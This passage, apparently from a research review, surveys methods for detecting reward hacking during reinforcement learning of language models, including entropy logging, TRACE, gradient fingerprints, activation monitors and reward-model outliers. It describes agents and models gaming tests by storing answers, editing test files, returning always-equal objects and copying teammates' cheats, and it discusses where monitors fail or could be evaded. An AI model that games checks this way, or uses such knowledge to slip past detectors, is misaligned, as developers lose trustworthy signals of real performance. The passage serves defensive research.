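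Exploitation can also become common without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

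In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Someone who knows which agents can see each other's work could look for such clusters, although a good honest solution would presumably spread between neighbours too. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it, so the pass rate in a group could jump soon after the first exploit appears, even if a reviewer catches it.

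## Training runs in which policy entropy was recorded

The training algorithm already computes the probability that the policy gives to each token (a word or part of a word), so developers can log the entropy of those probabilities alongside the scores with little extra computation. If entropy drops when a policy settles on a loophole, developers could detect the drop without hidden tests or a trusted policy.

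### One number for a method and a loophole

At position t of an answer y to a prompt x, the entropy is

Hₜ = −Σ π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and π is the probability the policy gives v after the tokens it has already written. Logs normally show the average of Hₜ over all positions and answers in a batch.

Suppose a coding model chooses among four ways to begin a task.

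| | Before training | Settled on a correct method | Settled on a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct method A | 25% | 97% | 1% |
| Correct method B | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Store the tests' answers | 25% | 1% | 97% |
| Edit the test file | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The formula uses only the probabilities, not what the options do, so the two trained policies have identical entropy. In real text, the honest policy might have higher average entropy because an honest program can be longer and more varied than a list of stored answers. But a model that mixes several exploits, as GPT-5 did on the impossible software repairs, could have higher entropy than one that always uses the same honest method.

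Training concentrates probability whether the policy is solving the task or exploiting a loophole. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the algorithm raises the probability of whatever succeeded. The next batch then contains more of it and fewer alternatives to reinforce, so the policy narrows further. An undeserved pass drives the same loop because it earns the same reward as a deserved one.

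Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the change in entropy to a covariance. For a small update, it is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

Here z(a) is the raw score that the network gives option a before converting scores into probabilities, and Δz(a) is how much the update changes that score. The covariance weights each option by its probability. If the update raises the scores of options that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls, whereas raising the scores of unlikely options increases entropy.

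As a policy learns to exploit a loophole it rarely used at first, its entropy should rise and then fall. If it chooses an honest method 99% of the time and the loophole 1% of the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.056 nats. Entropy rises to 0.69 nats when the loophole reaches 50%, which Deng and colleagues call onset, and returns to 0.056 when the loophole reaches 99%. Someone who compared only the beginning and end of training would see no change. A better honest method replacing an older one would produce the same curve.

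The rise might also be too small to notice. If the choice occurs at a single token in a 1,000-token answer, the rise from 0.056 to 0.69 adds only about 0.0006 nats to the logged average. A visible change would have to come mostly from differences in the rest of the answer.

### Entropy in ordinary training

In many runs that trained models to reason, Cui and colleagues found that entropy dropped sharply early on and performance then levelled off. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout, which explains the steady fall. They fitted the relation between entropy H and performance R on downstream tests with

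R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Performance, R, reaches its maximum of b − a at zero entropy. Lowering entropy from 1 to 0.5 nats raises R by 1.07a, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds another 0.65a. Because R measures performance on separate tests, falling entropy accompanied real improvement in these runs. An alarm triggered by falling entropy would therefore go off constantly in ordinary training.

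Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They attribute the fall in policy entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning tokens in answers that scored above their group's average. Rewarding these answers narrowed the policy more than penalizing below-average ones did.

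Models can also improve without losing entropy. When Jin, Gao and colleagues added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting value, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Cui and colleagues saw a similar benefit from limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, which do the most to lower entropy. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, their method beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

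Even the direction of the relation between entropy and performance varies. Jin, Gao and colleagues computed rank correlations between the two during training on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Correlation of entropy with average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | −0.89 |
| Minerva | Mathematics | −0.15 |
| AMC 2023 | Mathematics | −0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 0.05 |
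| MATH500 | Mathematics | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 0.42 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.63 |

Lower policy entropy was associated with better programming but worse instruction following. Since the relationship reverses between two text benchmarks, it is unlikely to be consistent across domains as different as games and dialogue.

Training settings also strongly affect entropy. GRPO limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. Increasing this limit from 0.20 to 0.28 made entropy rise instead of fall, with no change in the reward. Less varied training data generally lowered entropy. A developer comparing a suspicious run with an earlier honest one would therefore have to keep all these settings the same.

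### Agents that act over many turns

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language-model agents to do household chores in a text world, shop on a simulated website, and answer questions with a search engine. Entropy fell at first, while the agents learned the correct format for their actions. It then rose sharply, subsided and rose again in repeated cycles. The reward often levelled off or fell during the rises.

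Li and colleagues explain the cycles by how similar correct and incorrect attempts look inside the network:

1. An update that makes an incorrect attempt less likely also makes similar correct attempts less likely.
2. The most likely responses lose probability, so entropy rises, as the covariance formula predicts.
3. The agent's attempts become more varied, so they interfere with each other less.
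4. Training reinforces the correct attempts again, and entropy subsides until the attempts are once more alike.

To test this explanation, they added a term to the training objective that pushes apart the network's internal representations of correct and incorrect attempts. Training became more stable, and success on the shopping task rose by about 3% for one model. A Llama run that had collapsed to 0% success reached about 80% with the added term. These results support the explanation, although the term might also help for other reasons.

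The rises come from unstable training rather than exploitation, because the proxy score does not improve. An observer reading the transcripts could still suspect an attempt to fool the evaluator, because during the rises agents repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that did not appear on the web page.

Entropy can also fall in agents. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With no control on entropy, the policy's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped improving. In a separate run, a 14-billion-parameter coding agent received a reward only for passing tests. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens. This fall was much steeper than the search agent's, but it came from a training collapse.

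Verma also warns against comparing entropy values between tasks. The highest entropy that different methods could sustain ranged from 2.68 to 3.84 in one group of runs and was about 0.8 in another, so any threshold set on one group would be meaningless on the other.

### The missing comparison

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a loophole, and log entropy in both runs. A literature search found no such pair. Verma's book comes close, because it also describes a search agent that exploited its reward. The reward gave points for behaviour such as using retrieved text, even when the answer was wrong. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Verma's timeline for this run includes the number of queries and the use of retrieved text, but not entropy.

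In the nearest match, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems to compare two kinds of reward. One run used GRPO with test results as the reward. Four others replaced the tests with different measures of the model's own certainty. One of these measures is the negative of the average entropy, which *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also uses as a reward.

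These runs use a model's certainty as a proxy for its correctness, on the theory that a model is more often right when it is sure. With negative entropy as the reward, accuracy on new programming problems peaked at 16.6% at step 30, then declined to 13.9%. Accuracy with the test-based reward reached 15.4% at step 100. With another certainty measure as the reward, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. True quality rises and falls in the same way when text is optimized against a reward model.

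| | Near the start | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Test-based reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Answer length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The entropy figures are estimates from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. They separate the two kinds of reward clearly, but the result is close to circular. The certainty rewards increase as entropy falls, so successful optimization lowers entropy. The comparison doesn't show that a model exploiting a flawed test suite would lose entropy in the same way.

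The effect on answer length was less consistent. In longer runs reported in the paper's appendix, training with three of the four certainty rewards ended with answers of about 8,000 to 8,180 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192. With 8 or 12 answers per problem instead of 16, the same rewards produced short answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the strength of the training signal determines whether answers get longer or shorter.

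Very short and very long answers can both raise average certainty. A short answer avoids difficult reasoning, where the next token is hard to predict, while a very long one can dilute the uncertain part with predictable text. For example, 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 1 followed by 7,000 fully predictable tokens average 0.125 overall. A monitor for exploitation that checked only for shrinking answers, or only for growing ones, would miss the other case.

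Under the test-based reward, lower entropy coincided with higher accuracy in one comparison. When Jin, Zhao and colleagues used each batch for three rounds of updates instead of one and changed the clipping setting, entropy ended at 0.66 and accuracy reached 17.7%, the highest in that comparison.

Rewarding uncertainty has the opposite effect on entropy. To stop his search agent's entropy from falling, Verma added a bonus for high entropy. When the bonus was too large, the model increased its reward by spreading probability over so many tokens that its output became incoherent. Verma describes this as the model gaming the bonus. This case and the certainty rewards show that exploitation can push entropy up or down, depending on what the evaluator rewards. The evidence that exploitation can raise entropy is one developer's account of a few runs, but the mechanism is simple.

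All these measurements come from language models, including those from the simulated household, where the agent acts by writing text. They don't show how entropy behaves when a policy finds an exploit in an Atari game or on a robot. A threshold from text could not carry over to most robots anyway, because a robot's actions are often continuous quantities, such as a motor's torque or a target position, and the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement. If a policy draws a position from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ · ln(2πeσ²), so switching from metres to centimetres adds ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, without changing the robot's behaviour.

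Entropy also misses exploitation by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged.

### Comparing entropy within a run

Entropy shows how much a policy's output still varies, but not what the policy has settled on or why. A sudden change in entropy is a reason to read some transcripts. Measures that compare answers within the same model are less affected by training settings, because those settings influence all the answers being compared.

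Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, used such a comparison to find test questions that a model had already seen during reinforcement learning. Low entropy alone was unreliable, because the model also became very certain on questions it had never seen. Their method therefore works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, and the detector records the entropy at each token.
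2. The model sees its own answer and receives an instruction to solve the question in a different way.
3. The detector compares the two entropy sequences using cosine similarity, which is high when the peaks and dips occur in the same places. It multiplies the result by the length of the shorter answer divided by that of the longer one.
4. A high score suggests that the model cannot leave a path it learned in training.

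The detector's AUROC averaged 0.70 for one 7-billion-parameter model and 0.64 for another across two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of logic puzzles. The best existing methods averaged 0.59 and 0.54, respectively, on the same two models. The mathematics results are quite uncertain because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, 15 of which the researchers put into the training data. With so few problems, the first model's AUROC of 0.72 on each mathematics set is only about two standard errors above chance.

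The method detects whether a question was in the training data, which is different from exploitation. One could adapt it by asking a model to solve a task another way and checking whether it repeats the same trick. But a model that has learned only one legitimate method would also repeat that method, so a high score would not distinguish exploitation from legitimate problem-solving.

*EDIS* (2026) argues that the order in which entropy rises and falls within a single answer helps distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning. An average over the whole answer would hide that order. Incorrect reasoning is not the same as exploitation, but incorrect answers that pass their tests would be a natural place to look for exploitation.

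Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, compare answers across different prompts. They split the entropy of a model's reasoning Z into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X), which ordinary entropy monitors track, measures how much the reasoning Z varies for the same prompt X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. If a model receives four equally common prompts and chooses evenly between two lines of reasoning for each, H(Z | X) is one bit.

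| | Variety for one prompt | Dependence on the prompt | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different lines of reasoning for each prompt | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| The same two lines for every prompt | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An ordinary entropy monitor would show 1 bit in both cases, although the second model's reasoning doesn't depend on the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this template collapse. To detect it, they calculate how likely each piece of reasoning in a batch would be under every prompt in that batch. If the reasoning depends on the question, its own prompt should usually give it the highest probability. If the model has fully collapsed, the calculation would match about 1.6% of the reasoning to the right prompt in a batch of 64. The calculation uses neither a true score nor a second model, so it passes the blindness test.

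They attribute template collapse to prompts where all the model's attempts earn nearly the same reward. Such prompts give the model little information about which attempts were better, so the parts of the training objective that ignore the prompt dominate the update. Rewards would be nearly equal if the model had found a loophole that works every time, or if it had fully mastered the task.

Across tasks including planning, mathematics, web navigation and code, one version of the mutual information measure had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance. The correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the measure as an indicator of performance, not of exploitation.

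Mutual information would probably detect the use of some loopholes better than others. A model that overrides the test function in the same way on every problem doesn't need to read the problem, so mutual information could fall sharply. A model that stores the answers printed in each problem has to read them, and its output would still differ between problems. Mutual information could then stay high even though the model had stopped solving the problems.

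## Traces inside the model: reasoning effort, activations and gradients

Policy entropy can be identical for a correct method and a loophole. Methods that use more detailed internal measurements are based on the hypothesis that exploiting a flaw takes different computation from doing the task, even when the output looks normal. For example, a model can copy a leaked answer and still write a page of plausible algebra above it. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that high scores take less computation to reach in an evaluator's blind spots.

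An exploit can take as much work as an honest solution, or more. Copying an answer takes less work than deriving it, but an agent that tampers with a timer to make its program look fast may work harder than an honest one. A detector that looks only for unusually low effort could therefore miss the tampering, while one that looks for any unusual computation might catch it.

### How early the reasoning earns the reward

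Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, measure effort by cutting a model's reasoning short. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. The model answers a problem, writing out its reasoning first.
2. The detector cuts the reasoning at several percentages of its length. At each cut it adds the marker that ends the reasoning, which forces the model to answer at once.
3. The evaluator scores these early answers. In mathematics, the detector samples five answers per cut and takes the share that earn the reward. In code, it takes one program per cut and the share of tests it passes, or 1 if the program triggers the evaluator's flaw.
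4. The area under the curve of reward against percentage of reasoning is the TRACE score.
5. An answer counts as an exploit if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

The invented numbers below show the average reward at each cut.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives the answer to a hard problem | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.30 |
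| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Honestly answers an easy problem | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

The last two rows are identical. A model that remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 needs no reasoning to earn the reward, so TRACE cannot distinguish it from a model that read the answer in the prompt. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem, because a model can guess before reasoning. Training may also teach a model to write long reasoning for problems it could already answer, which would raise its scores without any exploitation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing the trained and original models on problems without loopholes, but they did not test the correction.

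The researchers trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with planted flaws. In one mathematics setting, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the evaluator accepted any negative number. In the programming settings, either the prompt contained the solution or the evaluator accepted any program with the keyword "else". To label exploits of a leaked answer, they replaced that answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

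TRACE detected cheating better than text monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning and judge whether it looks like cheating. It had reported F1 gains of over 65% in mathematics, against a monitor with 72 billion parameters, and over 30% in code, against one with 32 billion. A separate test used answers from a single model, some written with a leaked solution available and some without. In mathematics, TRACE had an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, it had 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for the monitor.

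The method passes the blindness test, since it needs only the proxy score. There is also some evidence of separation, because the scores of honestly trained models stayed flat under one training algorithm and fell under another, GRPO. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the original model changed similarly whether or not the model was exploiting the flaw.

TRACE works by truncating a model's written reasoning. With the "else" loophole, the smallest model stopped writing any, so neither TRACE nor the text monitor could evaluate it. The two methods may still complement each other. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the model had to write out more of the exploit, and the text monitor caught it more easily.

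TRACE scores can also help identify an unknown flaw. The researchers sorted answers into two groups by score alone and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The language model found the disguised problem number with this grouping, but not when the researchers grouped the answers by the text monitor's verdicts.

### Gradient fingerprints

A gradient shows how a small training step would change a network's weights to make a given answer more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, hypothesize that exploiting and honest answers produce gradients that point in different directions. Their method, GRIFT, turns each answer into a short list of numbers and sorts the lists:

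1. It compares each layer's hidden representations with those of the layer before and selects the five layers where they change most.
2. It attaches adapters, small sets of extra weights, to those layers. It then computes the gradient of −log p(answer | prompt) for the adapters only, leaving the original weights fixed.
3. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving angles, and scales the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
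4. It divides the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearest cluster centre.
5. An inspector reads the 16 answers closest to each centre and labels one cluster as exploiting and the other as honest.
6. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, based on its squared distances d₋ and d₊ to the exploiting and honest centres:

score = e^(−d₋) / (e^(−d₋) + e^(−d₊))

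An answer with d₋ = 0.3 and d₊ = 0.9 scores about 0.65. In the experiments, the inspectors were language models that looked for suspicious patterns without being told what the loophole was. The method therefore needs no true score, but it works only if the exploit is recognizable in at least some of the 32 answers.

The table gives approximate F1 scores at checkpoints from the period when exploitation was spreading.

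| Task | Flaw | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic questions | Guessing among fixed choices | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Programming | Solution in the prompt | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Mathematics, early steps | Answer disguised as a problem number | higher than both | at most 53% | at most 43% |

TRACE did much better on mathematics in its own paper, where testing started only after the exploiting model's reward had overtaken the honest model's. For the logic questions, GPT-5 labeled responses by judging whether the reasoning supported the chosen answer, so a lucky guess with bad reasoning also counts as "exploitation".

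F1 scores are hard to compare between checkpoints because they depend on how common exploits are. If a share p of answers are exploits, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). That is 80% when two-thirds are exploits and about 95% when nine-tenths are.

GRIFT's F1 on mathematics dropped once more than 90% of answers exploited the flaw, although flagging every answer would have scored well at that point. Wang, Pham and colleagues attribute this to k-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size. With 950 exploits and 50 honest answers, for example, the exploits might form two equal groups whose centres are about half as far apart as the centres of exploits and honest answers. K-means would then fit the data better by splitting the exploits than by separating them from the honest answers. One of the resulting clusters may be labelled "honest" although it consists mostly of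 exploits.

The researchers consider this a minor problem because detection matters less once exploitation dominates. But the same problem can occur when exploits are rare. If only 5% of answers are exploits, k-means may split the honest answers instead, and METR reported a much lower rate of 0.7% for o3 on one set of software tasks.

The fingerprints seem to contain more than surface features such as text length and gradient size, neither of which clearly distinguished exploits from honest answers. At most checkpoints on mathematics, GRIFT also outperformed both clustering of hidden representations from the same layers and a classifier trained on them.

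Using the detector to choose training data gives further evidence that it separates honest answers from exploits. The researchers stopped training before exploitation took over, kept the rewarded answers that the detector classified as honest, and trained the model further on those. For mathematics and code, the table gives accuracy without credit for exploits; for logic, it gives ordinary test accuracy.

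| | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Selection by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Selection by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Original training continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |

A model trained without the loophole reached 48.4% in mathematics and 36.5% in code, so filtering recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

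### Activations during generation

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, examined a model's activations as it generated each token. They fine-tuned a Falcon, a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of examples in which a model games a stated evaluation.

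For several layers, the monitor passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them with a small number of active features. A linear classifier then estimates the probability that the activations came from the reward-hacking adapter. The monitor averages these probabilities over all tokens and layers and raises an alarm if the average is 0.5 or higher.

The researchers tested the monitor on held-out adapters whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The table gives its F1 score against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers.

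| Share of reward-hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are fairly high, but the monitor's training labels record which adapter produced the activations, not whether a particular answer exploited anything. The two sets of training data also differ in style and subject, so some of the signal could reflect those differences. The experiment did not include an adapter trained on an unrelated honest skill, which would have tested for this.

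The timing of the signal differed between model families. When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability of reward hacking started high and declined in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late when the share of reward-hacking data was low and stayed more even when the share was high. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

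### Signals that rise before exploitation

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* looks for a model's understanding of the gap between the task and the tests. This understanding might appear before an exploit does. The paper calls it PRIME and divides it into judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and identifying a way to exploit the tests.

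In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained on contest problems with three exploitable weaknesses in the test setup. One weakness let a program return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, about 65% of solutions scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the complete tests.

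The researchers measured PRIME by showing each checkpoint the same set of solutions and asking it three questions about them, one for each component. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers also recorded the checkpoint's activations just before each reply. For each component, they subtracted the average activations before low-scoring replies from the average before high-scoring ones to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far each checkpoint's activations pointed in that direction.

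| Component | First visible in activations (step) | First visible in replies (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting what the tests accept | 43 | 47 |
| Identifying an exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained exploitation, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began only around step 164. About 40 steps earlier, the share of known exploits for which the model's replies showed all three components (the combined score) had reached 0.35.

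The combined score also helped predict later exploitation. Among checkpoints that exploited the tests less than 5% of the time, those with high scores averaged a 37% exploitation rate twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. But high-scoring checkpoints also tend to come later in training, so the step number alone might predict part of this difference.

The activation results are less useful as an early warning than the table suggests. The researchers computed the directions at step 200, after exploitation had become common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints, so a developer at step 22 of a first run would not have had them. The combined score has a similar limitation because it uses solutions that the complete tests have already identified as exploits. The AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 measure how well the directions predict high-scoring replies, not how well they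 detect exploiting solutions.

Another experiment shows that PRIME can stay high when a model rarely exploits its tests. At step 180, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. The exploitation rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed around 0.73. When the flawed tests returned, exploitation was back at 25% after 22 steps, much faster than in the original training. A high score can therefore indicate a real risk that exploitation will return, but using it to detect current exploitation would give false alarms throughout the period of low exploitation.

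Removing all three directions from the activations reduced exploitation by 26 percentage points and lowered accuracy on a separate coding test only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. This suggests that the directions help produce exploitation. However, removing them also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the flawed tests and increased ordinary failures, so it affected more than exploitation.

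### Traces in reward models and chatbots

The evaluator can have internal traces too when it is a reward model. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each answer into a short internal representation, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest. The extended version by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, writes the training objective as

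I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

X is the pair of answers that the reward model compares, S is the model's internal representation, and Y is the human preference. The first term rewards information in S about the preference, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes other information in S about the text.

Miao, Ding and colleagues compare each new answer with answers from the chatbot before reinforcement learning. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

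D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where s is the new answer's representation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier ones. This distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. Suppose the representation has two independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving 0.5 units along the first gives a distance of 0.5, while moving 0.5 units along the second gives a distance of 5.

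If the earlier representations are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so the method can flag any answer more extreme than 99% of the earlier ones. In the two-feature example, the cutoff is a distance of about 3.03. The share of flagged answers, which the researchers call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, should be about 1% for an unchanged chatbot and rise as exploitation becomes more common.

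Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay much further out in the reward model's internal representation than other answers from the same trained chatbots. Those other answers stayed close to answers from before training, so the measure seems to detect more than the fact that training changed the chatbot. But GPT-4 worked from a list of common patterns, such as redundancy and excessive caution, so it could have labelled an unfamiliar exploit as normal. Ordinary reward models did not show these outliers, so a developer has to train the special kind to use this measure. It cannot be applied to a game counter or test suite, which has no internal representation.

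*IR³* (2026) later tested InfoRM as a way to prevent exploitation rather than detect it. IR³'s own method, which identifies and suppresses the features behind an exploit, did better than InfoRM on every type of exploitation tested. This comparison gives little evidence about how well InfoRM's outliers detect exploitation.

Energy loss is a simpler measure, taken from the chatbot itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define it for a layer as

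ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the activations entering or leaving a layer. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 0.5), the energy loss is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. The researchers average the energy loss over the tokens of an answer and focus on the final layer, where the pattern was most consistent.

Energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all the models tested, on both dialogue and summarization. It rose more for answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking. A rise alone therefore doesn't distinguish reward hacking from ordinary training. Only an excessive rise is suspicious, and the threshold depends on the model and the task.

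The paper also offers a theoretical explanation, that higher energy loss limits how much an answer can depend on its prompt. It proves that

I(X; Y) ≤ (1/2σ²) · E[(ΔE + α)²] + log √(2πσ²)

Here X is the prompt, Y the answer, σ a positive constant and α the average output energy minus the average input energy. The researchers note that increasing the energy loss ΔE lowers this limit when ΔE is below −α and raises it when ΔE is above −α.

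By this definition, α is exactly minus the average energy loss, so the expectation in the formula is the variance of the energy loss. If energy loss rose by the same amount for every prompt, the limit would not change. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a higher average energy loss to make answers less relevant. The support for the measure comes from the experiments, which found that answers with excessive energy loss depended less on their prompts.

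Penalizing increases in energy loss during training also helped. For one Llama model on a general set of prompts, GPT-4 judged the resulting answers better than those from ordinary PPO in 68% of comparisons and worse in 12%. But once training penalizes a signal, a low value is weaker evidence of honesty. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would teach models to exploit flaws in ways that keep the score low.

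### Training in one domain and testing in another

A method can work in several domains because its procedure is general, even if each fitted detector works in only one. The table shows what each study fitted and how much the test setting differed from the one used for fitting.

| Method | What the researchers fitted | Furthest test of the same fitted detector |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | A threshold from the model before training | The same type of task |
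| Gradient fingerprints | Two clusters and their labels | The same task |
| Activation monitor | Autoencoders and classifiers for each model | New mixtures of the same training data |
| PRIME | Directions in the activations | New exploits in coding |
| InfoRM | A reward model and a reference distribution | Answers to new sets of text prompts |
| Energy loss | No fixed threshold | Not applicable |

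GRIFT's recipe worked in mathematics, code and logic, but the researchers fitted and labelled new clusters for each task. GRIFT's fingerprints also depend on the weights of the model that produced them, so clusters from one model would be meaningless for another with a different architecture. PRIME's directions recognized a type of exploit that the researchers had left out when fitting them, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, but all the training runs involved code with the same kind of tests.

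Tests of detectors that read transcripts have been somewhat harder. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned language models as detectors, leaving out a different collection of transcripts each time. Training on the other collections improved the average AUROC on five of the six left out.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an internal trace can carry over from one domain to another. The study used 103 long transcripts of a Qwen model attempting impossible programming tasks, and 42 of the transcripts ended in a successful exploit. A language model labelled the passages where the Qwen model planned an exploit and those where it explicitly declined one.

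Both kinds of passage differed from ordinary reasoning in partly the same way, probably because both occur when the model is about to act. The directions for exploiting and declining had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. A detector that only contrasted exploits with ordinary reasoning could therefore also flag honest decisions. Meek and colleagues subtracted the direction for declining from the direction for exploiting to remove what they share.

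Limiting how far the model's activations could move in the resulting direction reduced exploitation in coding. Applying the same limit to directions found in coding also reduced exploitation in natural-language tasks, without a significant loss of ability. This suggests that exploits in the two domains share some of their computation. Because these results are about changing behaviour, they don't show how many exploits a detector fitted on code would catch in dialogue, or how many false alarms it would raise.

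*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a detector, called the Auditor, on one kind of exploitation and tests it on another. When the two kinds were sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needlessly long answers, the AUROC was 0.75–0.77, close to the results within a single domain. When one of them was gaming code tests, it fell to 0.55–0.62, only slightly better than guessing. The paper links this drop to the internal representations, where code gaming forms its own cluster.

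Exploitation transferred between domains more readily than the detector did. Training a model to game code tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. A detector fitted only on the domain where the exploitation began could therefore miss much of the exploitation in other domains.

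## A direct test of transfer between control tasks and language models

Researchers have tested activation- and gradient-based detectors almost entirely on language models. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) examines how much of a method for detecting exploitation in games and simulated robots carries over to language models. The method, called the Evaluator Stress Test, changes something that should not matter, such as the layout of an answer or a detail of a simulator's physics. The change should remove gains that depend on the irrelevant detail and leave real improvements intact.

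### The two datasets

| | Control tasks | Language models |
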